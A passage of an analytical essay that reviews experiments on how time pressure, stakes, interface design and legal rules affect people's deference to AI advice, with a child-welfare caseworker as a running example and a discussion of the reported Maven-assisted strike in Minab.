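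Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after ten, five or two seconds, but people could take as long as they liked to answer. After answering, they saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system and gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

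People changed their answers on 14.8 per cent of pairs after ten seconds of viewing, 17.0 per cent after five and 17.7 per cent after two. But Hua and colleagues point out that people who had seen the photographs only briefly made more mistakes to begin with, so an accurate system contradicted them more often.

The published averages allow a rough correction for this. They imply that people's first answers were right about 68 per cent of the time after ten seconds and 63 per cent after two. If people did equally well on the pairs the system got right and the pairs it got wrong, the system disagreed with them on about 35 per cent of pairs after ten seconds and 39 per cent after two. Assuming they changed their answers only when it disagreed, they did so in roughly 42 per cent of disagreements after ten seconds and 45 per cent after two. More than half of the extra following after two seconds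 therefore came from the system disagreeing with people more often.

Hua and colleagues found no significant increase in how often hurried people accepted the system's errors, though they had predicted one. A wrong verdict reduced people's accuracy by 31 per cent of its starting level when they had ten seconds of viewing and by 44 per cent when they had two. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Overall, people deferred too little. Their final answers were right less than 80 per cent of the time at every speed, and they would have done better by always accepting the system's verdict.

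Results from luggage screening are mixed. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. When the computer's advice came before the inspection, time pressure made people less accurate whether or not they had advice. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure reduced accuracy only for people without advice.

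In Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey's *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), 45 novices had five or ten seconds to search an X-ray of luggage for a gun or knife. They uncovered the image piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could see how much they had searched. Hurried people made more mistakes, but there was no evidence that they relied more on the computer. They had little reason to, because the computer was right 85 per cent of the time and people working alone were right 88 per cent. Rieger and colleagues add that their time limits were milder than those in earlier studies that did find more reliance.

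One of those earlier studies is probably *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, in which people searching for targets in a simulated drone task were more likely to depend on the computer when time was short. Such dependence can be useful. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes how people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried people followed it and did at least as well. The later experiment suggests that time pressure helps in this way only when the target is hard to find.

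Following more can also mean checking less. In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people looking for target letters in a simulated medical image searched less of it when time was short, and also when a highly reliable system advised them. Time pressure worsened performance only when people worked without the system, so checking less did little harm when they had it. It might have done more harm if the system had often been wrong.

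Explaining the advice may not offset the effects of time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, had people accept or reject a computer's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25, even when the system was more transparent. This doesn't show that they deferred more, since hurried people can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice.

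### Higher stakes

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, invented a bone disease and a species of block-shaped creatures that could catch it. Volunteers diagnosed 40 of these creatures from pictures, first alone and then with an AI system that diagnosed 28 of them correctly. For some volunteers, the disease was mild, and they could lose a bonus of £1.50 if they were less than 75 per cent accurate. For others, it was life-threatening, the screen displayed a warning, and they could lose £4.50 if they were less than 90 per cent accurate.

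Johnson expected higher stakes to make people more careful. They did take longer over each diagnosis with the AI, but they were wrong more often when the AI was wrong. People who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct answer that the AI contradicted when the stakes were low, but not when they were high. Johnson suggests that the volunteers may have doubted their own judgement, or wanted to share the responsibility.

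The evidence for this is limited. Only 52 people remained in the analysis. When Johnson looked only at cases in which people had first been right and the AI wrong, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.054). Both groups rated the task's importance at a median of 5 out of 5, so the life-threatening version may not have felt more important. Because the bonus, accuracy target, disease description and warning all changed together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

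Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested financial penalties and time limits separately. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, then showed them the AI's opinion and let them answer again. The AI was right about half of the reviews. People earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. For some reviews, they also lost 80 cents for a wrong answer, and for others, they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

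The threat of losing money had different effects depending on how the AI's advice was explained. With no explanation, the threat made people abandon slightly more of their own correct answers. When the AI highlighted the words behind its opinion, people under threat accepted more of its good advice and kept their own correct answers as often as they did without the threat. When the explanation was a paragraph written by ChatGPT, the threat made people accept less good advice and abandon more of their own correct answers.

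The time limit had a more consistent effect. Among people who saw either type of explanation, it reduced both the share of good advice they accepted and the share of correct answers they kept. Haduong and Smith think hurried people relied heavily on the AI, and one participant admitted that they "just went with it". But if people had simply deferred more, they should have accepted more good advice as well as bad, so the pattern looks more like poorer judgement about when to defer.

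These differences were small. In the researchers' statistical models, pressure predicted how accurate people were but not how well they used the AI's advice. The volunteers in both experiments risked only a smaller payment, whereas the elected judges might lose their jobs over a single decision.

### Smoke and fire alarms

In the best-known experiment on urgency, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot led volunteers to a conference room. It performed badly on the way for half of the people in the main experiment. While they were in the room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the building and set off a fire alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by. All 26 people followed the robot's direction.

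*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes a project with 42 volunteers in all, most of them college students. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot". Some volunteers saw the robot break down beforehand and still followed it during the alarm. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

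The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency, but there are simpler explanations. The volunteers may have assumed that the building's safety staff had programmed the robot and that it knew where the fire was. They also knew they were in a study, and the researchers had asked them to follow this robot a few minutes earlier. Following it was not anticipatory compliance, because the robot was pointing out where to go in the smoke.

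The experiment also can't show that the alarm made the difference, because everyone heard it. The researchers' earlier virtual experiments offer a rough comparison, since people in those did not follow a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* proposes that physical danger may make people more willing to pass responsibility to a robot. But a physical building differs from a computer game in many other ways. For example, ignoring a robot takes more nerve when it is standing in front of you.

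A later experiment in a real building had a similar result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning while people were taking part in a study with a robot. The robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95 per cent of the 112 people followed it.

People were much less willing to follow in a virtual office where an emergency interrupted their task. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports how many followed a robot that led them all the way to an exit, and how many followed a series of robots that each pointed towards the next:

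| What people had seen | One robot led them | Several robots pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake and no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake by the robot | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both the mistake and the crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

Everyone in the studies in the table faced an emergency, yet many followed the crowd instead of the machine, so an emergency alone doesn't make people follow a machine. Penney's theory of conformity would predict this, but people may also follow a crowd because it might know where the exit is. Wagner cautions that simulations may not frighten anybody, and that creating a convincing emergency without endangering people is hard. These experiments don't show how people would behave in a fire they believed was real.

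### When only the wording is urgent

None of these experiments varied only how urgent a message sounded. The closest is probably Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues' *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), which used the same kind of virtual office, with a robot that had made mistakes and a crowd running the other way. Every participant saw a countdown of the time left to get out, and the researchers varied what the robot told them.

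In an earlier experiment, 12 per cent of people had followed a silent robot. When the robot asked politely whether they would like to follow, 22 per cent did. Adding "because I am a robot" raised the figure to 25 per cent, and "because I am an emergency robot" raised it to 32 per cent. When the robot said it knew the closest exit, 44 per cent followed. These messages differed in the reason they gave, not in how urgent they sounded, so the results are better evidence of persuasion than of urgency framing.

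Nayyar and colleagues then tested a longer message that mentioned the emergency, described people hurrying out and explained how the robot knew the way. About 39 per cent followed it, compared with 42 per cent for a short message about the closest exit, a difference that chance could easily explain. The long message also delayed people by about seven seconds. Mentioning the emergency didn't seem to help much, but people could already see there was one, and the message contained too much other information to isolate the effect of mentioning it.

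In *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself*, Shajari, Liu and colleagues (2026) also studied what happens when an AI hurries people. Thirty computing students played Pac-Man alone for five minutes, then watched an AI agent play. Every 50 steps or so, the agent asked which way to go. In one five-minute round, the students could take as long as they liked to answer. In the other, the agent ignored any advice that took longer than five seconds. Half the students had the time limit in the first round and half in the second.

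Before playing with the agent, 20 per cent of the students agreed that they trusted AI agents in general. Afterwards, 70 per cent agreed that they trusted this one, and the order of the rounds made little difference. Because the two questions were different, this doesn't necessarily mean that their trust had risen. Self-confidence did depend on the order. Of the 15 students who began with the time limit, 8 agreed that their confidence had fallen, compared with none of the 15 who began without it.

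Shajari and colleagues conclude that people need time to get used to an AI before it starts to hurry them. This is plausible, but every student played both rounds before answering the questions, so the experiment compared two orders of the rounds rather than urgency with no urgency. It also didn't test deference, because the AI asked the students for advice and gave them no recommendation to follow or reject.

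Lower confidence could still lead to deference in other tasks. In the face-matching experiment, people who were guessing changed their answer to match a correct verdict 30 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for people who felt certain. The percentages were almost the same when the verdict was wrong. If hurrying people makes them doubt themselves, it may make them easier to sway even after the time limit is lifted. To find out, the researchers would have to give the Pac-Man students a different task, with the AI as adviser.

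In the hotel-review experiment, people took about 30 seconds over a review when they had no time limit. With a 30-second limit and a clock on the screen, they took about 20, although they would have lost nothing by using the other ten. This hints that a timer can make people hurry more than they need to, so some of the harm may have come from feeling rushed rather than from lack of time.

The child welfare office could test urgency framing by adding the word "urgent" to a random half of scores, without changing the deadline or the reports. If caseworkers followed more of the labelled scores, they might be deferring to their managers or taking the word as evidence that the child was in danger. As in the earlier test, hiding some scores from managers would help distinguish these explanations.

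### Maven and the Minab school strike

Time pressure, high stakes and alarm can occur together in war. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

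Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. People may still have deferred to the software, since a person can make the final decision without forming an independent view of the target.

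A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. This average isn't comparable to the ten-second countdown in the pathology experiment, because it doesn't show how long anyone had to examine a target. Many people may have worked at the same time, and they may have prepared some of the targets long before the war. A useful comparison would need the time they spent on the school, which isn't public.

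The explanations in the press also point to different failures. If the intelligence was out of date, even a careful check of the software's output against the same records would have found no discrepancy. More time would have helped only if someone had also looked for newer information. If people gave warnings that others ignored, at least some of those involved did not defer, much as Colleen Taylor did not defer to the Robodebt figures. The important question would then be why the people who received the warnings went ahead.

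The people who approved the strike may have trusted the software, had too little time, or been following an order to strike quickly. They may also have guessed that their commanders wanted speed. Only acting on that guess would be anticipatory compliance, and they would be complying with their commanders' wishes more than with the software's output. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need the orders about the pace of strikes, the warnings and the names of those who received them, and a record of what each person believed about the building before approving the strike.

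## Which ways of presenting AI output keep judgment independent?

When the caseworker opens the report about the nine-year-old, she sees the score of 16 at the top of the screen, above the neighbour's account. Her office could hide the score until she has written down her own estimate, warn her that the software makes mistakes, or show her which facts raised the score. It could also replace the score with an alert to check the father's address. Researchers have tested versions of all these changes, but most of the tests measure whether people make better decisions with the AI, not whether they feel free to disagree with it.

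### Answering before the AI does

People who see a number first tend to anchor on it, so their own estimates stay close to it. Those who decide before seeing the AI's answer avoid the anchor and can compare the advice with their own view.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. A face recognition system gave verdicts that were right 92.5 per cent of the time. For one set of 40 pairs, the verdict appeared beside the photographs. For another set, people answered first, and the verdict appeared only if it contradicted them, after which they answered again. Nobody told them to follow it, and the most accurate tenth earned a bonus. The published percentages imply the following mistakes in every 100 pairs:

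| Mistake | Verdict shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Accepted a wrong verdict after seeing it | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Made the same mistake as the system, so never saw its verdict | – | 1.9 |
| Total | 7.7 | 6.8 |

Kokje and colleagues count only the second row as overreliance, which answering first cut by more than half. But people who answered first agreed with more of the system's wrong verdicts overall (2.8 in 100 pairs, compared with 2.1), because the system showed them nothing when they had already made the same mistake. The difference between these totals could easily be due to chance.

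There was also little overreliance to remove. On the pairs the system got wrong, people's unaided first answers matched its mistake 26 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for people who saw the verdict at once. When those who had first answered unaided gave their second answer, the figure was 38 per cent, because some who had been right switched to the system's wrong answer.

Answering first helped mainly when the system was right, because people corrected their own errors after seeing that its answer differed from theirs. When people answered first and then kept their answer against the system's, they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent when they saw the system's answer at once and rejected it. Overriding the system improves accuracy only if people are right more than half the time when they do it, so those who answered first did slightly better than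 the system alone and the others slightly worse.

The procedure also lets an office measure how often staff disagree with the software and then adopt its verdict, a figure it otherwise lacks. In this experiment, people disagreed with the system on about 15 per cent of pairs and switched to its verdict in 44 per cent of those cases.

An office could also leave the caseworker's task unchanged and move the score below the evidence. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change with shopping. They showed 278 people four products from Amazon, such as a camera and a dog leash. People rated each product three times: after reading its description, after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and after reading whichever they had not yet read.

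An AI summary shown before the reviews moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the summary leaned. A summary shown after the reviews moved them by about 0.4 points. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. In about 28 per cent of cases, people underestimated the summary, ranking the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved their rating further.

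This is good evidence that order matters, but it doesn't show that people who read the summary first judged badly. A sensible reader might respond this way, because a summary adds little once someone has read the reviews, while reviews can add detail to a summary. Wang and colleagues also made each summary entirely positive or entirely negative, which real ones seldom are, and the ratings had no right answer. A caseworker who reads the neighbour's account before the score would probably give the score less weight, but whether she would make better decisions depends on how good the score is.

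### Making people think first

Asking people for their own answer first is one form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they can accept AI output. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before they saw its recommendation, some had to click to see it, and others had to wait while the AI appeared to work. The researchers compared these designs with ones that showed a recommendation and an explanation straight away.

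People accepted fewer wrong recommendations under cognitive forcing. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Shaw and Nave later found that people who enjoy it less are more likely to defer to a chatbot, so cognitive forcing may least help the people who most need it. Staff are also likely to find ways around a step they dislike. For example, a caseworker who must enter an estimate before seeing the score can type 50 every time.

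Buçinca and colleagues pooled the results of their three designs, which makes it hard to tell how well each one works. Kokje and colleagues tested one of them separately, letting 80 people press a key if they wanted to see the face recognition system's verdict. People asked for it on 27 per cent of the face pairs and were no more accurate overall than when it appeared automatically. They seemed to ask when they were unsure, and they followed the verdicts they asked for more often than automatic ones. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the system's mistakes but also missed correct verdicts that would have corrected their own mistakes.

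Results for explanations on demand are just as mixed. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papenkordt in which people who asked for an explanation relied on the AI more. They rejected less of its good advice but accepted as much of its bad advice as before.

All these steps take time, and the people who defer most may be those with the least time to spare. Siddharth Swaroop, Buçinca and two colleagues studied this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), using logic puzzles. They started from the premise that relying on an AI saves time, which is worthwhile when the AI is probably right. Time pressure changed which kinds of AI help were most useful. People prone to overreliance, who often accepted wrong advice, also used the various kinds of help differently from those who rarely did. Swaroop and colleagues therefore suggest adapting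 the help to the person and the task rather than choosing one design for everybody.

Suppose a first estimate takes the child welfare caseworker six extra minutes on each of 40 reports a week, or four hours in total. If it reduced her mistakes by as much as in the face-matching experiment, where the difference was uncertain, she would avoid roughly one mistake every three weeks, for twelve hours of extra work. That time would be well spent if the mistake would have left a child in danger, but not if it would have led to a needless home visit. The office could save most of the time by asking for a first estimate only on reports where a mistake would be serious.

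### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Warning people that an AI can make mistakes takes almost no time. It should lower their trust, so that they check more of what the AI tells them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. Participants sorted samples of dark and light cells, as in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about all ten that had one particular mix of cells. They then sorted another 25 samples without the AI. The table shows how often they were wrong about the mix the AI always got wrong.

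| Experiment | What the researchers told people | Wrong with AI advice | Wrong later, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| | Only that AI can reduce human error | 30% | 28% |
| Third | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
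| | Only that AI can reduce human error | 35% | 24% |
| | AI can make mistakes, but they never had its advice | 4% (no advice) | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that 20 per cent of the advice was wrong did better than those who read nothing about accuracy, although the difference was clear only in the second half of the advised samples. The gap between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could be due to chance. The general warning worked in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was giving advice. In these two experiments combined, the error rate was about 24 per cent with the warning and 32 per cent without it, so the warning probably helps somewhat. But in the third experiment, people who never had the AI made far fewer mistakes than either group that did.

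Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the third experiment still protected people when they later worked alone. Their reason is that warned people then did about as well as people who had never had the AI, whereas unwarned people did worse. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other at that stage, so the evidence for lasting protection is weak.

People in the first experiment who had read nothing about accuracy still guessed afterwards that 22 per cent of the advice had been wrong, close to the true figure of 17 per cent. They had evidently noticed that the AI made mistakes, but many followed its wrong advice anyway. The warnings did not obviously reduce accuracy, since people in this experiment did about equally well on the other samples regardless of what they had read.

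More checking doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people, mostly students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. Those who had read that similar systems make errors opened about 15 detailed pages for the first job, compared with 8 for those who had read only general information. They also thought more highly of their own choices, but they picked about the same number of suitable applicants. Every group averaged more than four suitable picks out of five, so the task may have been too easy to show a difference.

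The reminder of legal responsibility made people feel more responsible but didn't significantly increase checking. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that employers could go beyond warnings by planting errors in the system and pointing them out when staff miss them, since experiencing a failure tends to affect people more than reading about one. A child welfare office would have to make sure nobody acted on a planted error.

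### Explaining the advice

An explanation should let people see when an AI's reasoning is faulty. If the screen lists the father's old convictions as the main reason for the 16, the caseworker can tell at once what the software has missed. But an explanation can also make the AI look competent, so people check it less.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for both effects in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). They asked 200 people whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. People could change their answers after seeing an AI's answer, and about half of them also saw which features of the car had influenced it. The AI had been right 98 per cent of the time, but the researchers altered its data so that it was wrong about half of the cars. On average, each person switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once and corrected a mistake 0.6 times, so seeing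 the AI's answers made people less accurate overall.

People who found the AI more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong advice. Among people with similar levels of trust and similar views about responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent accepted less wrong advice, as designers hope. Overall, though, people who found the AI more transparent accepted more of both correct and wrong advice.

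This pattern doesn't show that explanations cause people to accept wrong advice. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent people found the AI. People rated its transparency only after finishing the task, so some may have called the AI clear because they had followed it all along. The explanations themselves were only weakly correlated with accepting wrong advice (0.11), which could easily be due to chance. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that an explanation will protect people.

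A very simple explanation did no better in another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments. All 77 participants saw the face recognition system's verdict, and they could sometimes press a key to see how similar it rated the two faces, as a percentage. They did so on 13 per cent of pairs, apparently when they already doubted the verdict. After seeing the rating, they followed the verdict less often than usual and made more mistakes when it was right. They couldn't tell from the percentage whether their doubts were justified.

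### Alerts instead of instructions

An alert marks a decision as deserving attention without recommending an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared alerts with recommendations in a 2025 study of about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, players received the best move from a chess program at certain critical moments. In others, they received only an alert that the moment was critical, and in the rest they received no help.

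Players did better with either kind of help than with none. Recommendations improved the immediate move more than alerts did, but afterwards players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Alerts made them slow down and think, and their later moves improved too. Strong players got more than 70 per cent of the benefit of recommendations from alerts alone. Weaker players got less, since knowing that a position is critical doesn't help much if you can't work out what to do.

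Poulidis and colleagues think that recommendations interrupted the players' thinking and reduced their effort. But players may struggle after a recommendation even if they are thinking as hard as before, because a very strong program may choose a move that leads to a position they don't understand. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), another study of chess, points out that recommending the strongest move assumes the player can follow it up equally well. If a player will get only one piece of advice, it should be the move that gives that player the best prospects.

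The program's advice was extremely accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether alerts help people catch an AI's mistakes. Alerts can also lead to errors of omission, since a caseworker who gets an alert on every dangerous-looking report may read the others less carefully.

### Who can see the first answer

All these changes are meant for people who trust the AI too much or think too little, but the caseworker already doubts the score and signs because of her managers. None of the experiments threatened people with a penalty for disagreeing with the AI, so they can't show what would help her. Kupfer and colleagues came closest by telling one group they would have to answer questions about their reasons, but those people expected the questions whether or not they followed the AI.

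Some of the changes might reduce her fear in a different way. A warning that a fifth of high scores are wrong tells her nothing new, but if her managers have put it in writing, they will find it harder to blame her for doubting a score. Mock jurors judging radiologists were more lenient when they knew how often the AI's warnings were false. An alert to check the father's address may also help because it gives her no recommendation to override, although she may still worry about closing a report after an alert.

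An explanation could save her some paperwork. If the screen already lists the father's convictions, she only has to add that he has moved out. In the earlier example, with 9 units of blame for a wrong override, 1 for following a wrong score and 0.5 for the paperwork, she had to be 95 per cent sure before she would override. If the explanation reduced the figure for paperwork to 0.1, her threshold would fall only to 91 per cent, because the blame deters her much more than the paperwork does.

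Recording her own answer first could change how much she is blamed. Suppose she writes that she would close the report, then sees the score of 16 and opens an investigation that turns out to be needless. Anyone who reads the file can see that she was right at first and then deferred to the score. If that raises the blame for following a wrong score from 1 to 3, her threshold for overriding it, leaving paperwork aside, falls from 90 to 75 per cent. The record may also protect her if she overrides the score and is wrong, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

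The same record of a caseworker's own estimate exposes her if her managers use it to find out who disagrees with the software. It shows them doubts that would otherwise stay hidden when she follows the score. She may then start to guess the score and enter that guess as her own estimate. This would be anticipatory compliance before she sees the output, and the step would no longer capture her independent judgment.

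The office could avoid some of this by sealing each first answer, letting only the caseworker unseal it in her own defence, and giving managers just the monthly totals. But she would have to trust the seal, and totals don't hide much in a small office. If three people handle all the reports and the total shows one disagreement, her managers may have a good idea whose it was.

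## Which rules protect the person who disagrees?

A better screen does little to help a caseworker who already thinks the score of 16 is wrong but signs because of her managers. Rules might help her more. They can give her the power to override the score, reduce the downsides of doing so, or make it more likely that somebody notices when she follows a wrong score.

In the earlier example, she expected 9 units of blame for a wrong override and 1 for following a wrong score, so she had to be 90 per cent sure the score was wrong before she would override it. A rule that cut the blame for a wrong override to 3 would lower this threshold to 75 per cent. Audits that raised the blame for following a wrong score to 3 would do the same, and an office that did both would lower it to 50 per cent. A rule that confirmed her right to override would leave the threshold at 90 per cent, because she already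 had that right.

### The power to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, policing and public benefits. Companies that supply these systems must enable the people who oversee them to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, and to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation.

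A supplier could try to meet the awareness duty with a paragraph in the manual, but knowing that they may rely too much on a machine doesn't necessarily stop people from doing it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that the Act treats automation bias as trusting the output too much. The caseworker already distrusts the score, so a reminder about overreliance won't help her. The right to override is more relevant, but a supplier can't control what her managers do if she uses it.

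Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. The same resemblance can also mislead both people. In Detroit, a security contractor picked out Robert Williams, the wrong man, after the software had.

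None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law published on 24 July, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

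EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender in Germany had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

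The ruling makes deference legally important even if nobody ordered it. A bank that never told its staff to follow the score may still draw strongly on it because the staff are afraid to depart from it. But the ruling protects the applicant, not the loan officer, and the court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly". Banks and credit agencies that want to avoid the restrictions therefore have a reason to encourage disagreement, or at least to have some on record.

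The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act also allows solely automated decisions in more situations than before, provided that the people affected can contest them and have a human intervene.

This test should catch an official who approves scores without reading the files. It would probably miss the caseworker, because her involvement was meaningful by most measures. She read the file, spoke to the neighbour, formed her own view and had the authority to act on it, but she still signed the decision the score implied.

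### Overseers who were free to disagree

In an experiment on hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, people were fully free to override the AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

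About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both. Nobody told the professionals to follow the AI, and the researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always accepting the AI's choice.

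This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI this bias disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a bias against women. The fair AI did not reduce the bias against Italians. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one, so being free to override the AI didn't reliably make the outcome fairer.

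No employer was watching the participants in this experiment. The evidence that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness came from interviews and workshops with 13 of them. These 13 saw themselves as representing their employer's view and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, but so small a group of volunteers can't show how common this is. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right, which few offices provide.

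EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, calls for more than human checks.

### Protection from dismissal

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes closer to protecting a person who disagrees. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, whose software assigns work and can suspend workers. The directive requires these companies to have enough people overseeing the software, with the authority to override it. These overseers must be protected from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing this job. Only a human may decide to suspend a worker or close an account.

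Suppose an overseer reinstates a courier whom the software flagged for fraud, and the flag turns out to have been correct. The company is not allowed to punish the overseer for overriding the software. But it could move her to a worse job six months later and call it a reorganisation, and she might struggle to prove that the override was the real reason. The directive makes proof easier for couriers and drivers who say they lost their work for using their rights under it. Once they establish facts that suggest this, the company has to prove it had another reason. The directive does not expressly give overseers the same advantage.

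Couriers and drivers also comply out of fear. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, in which drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. If nobody had told them to accept every ride, this was anticipatory compliance, though the evidence is self-reported. Protecting an overseer in the company's office would help these workers only indirectly, by making someone more likely to reverse an unfair suspension.

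Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, as Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, adds that unions expect some countries to weaken their existing labour laws.

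The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) quotes a commissioner who urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The EU's court can fine those that don't, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late to implement a directive that protects whistleblowers. The protection of overseers is too new for anyone to know whether it makes them more willing to override the system.

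The AI Act has no comparable protection. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that neither the Act nor the EU's data protection law does enough to integrate human overseers into the way organisations are governed. Data protection law does protect one kind of internal critic. An employer may not dismiss or penalise a data protection officer for doing her job, and a similar rule for overseers would be easy to draft.

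EU lawmakers have also proposed human oversight of every decision that management software makes or supports at work, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*. The proposal would create many more overseers, who would also need protection.

### Reasons for following the score

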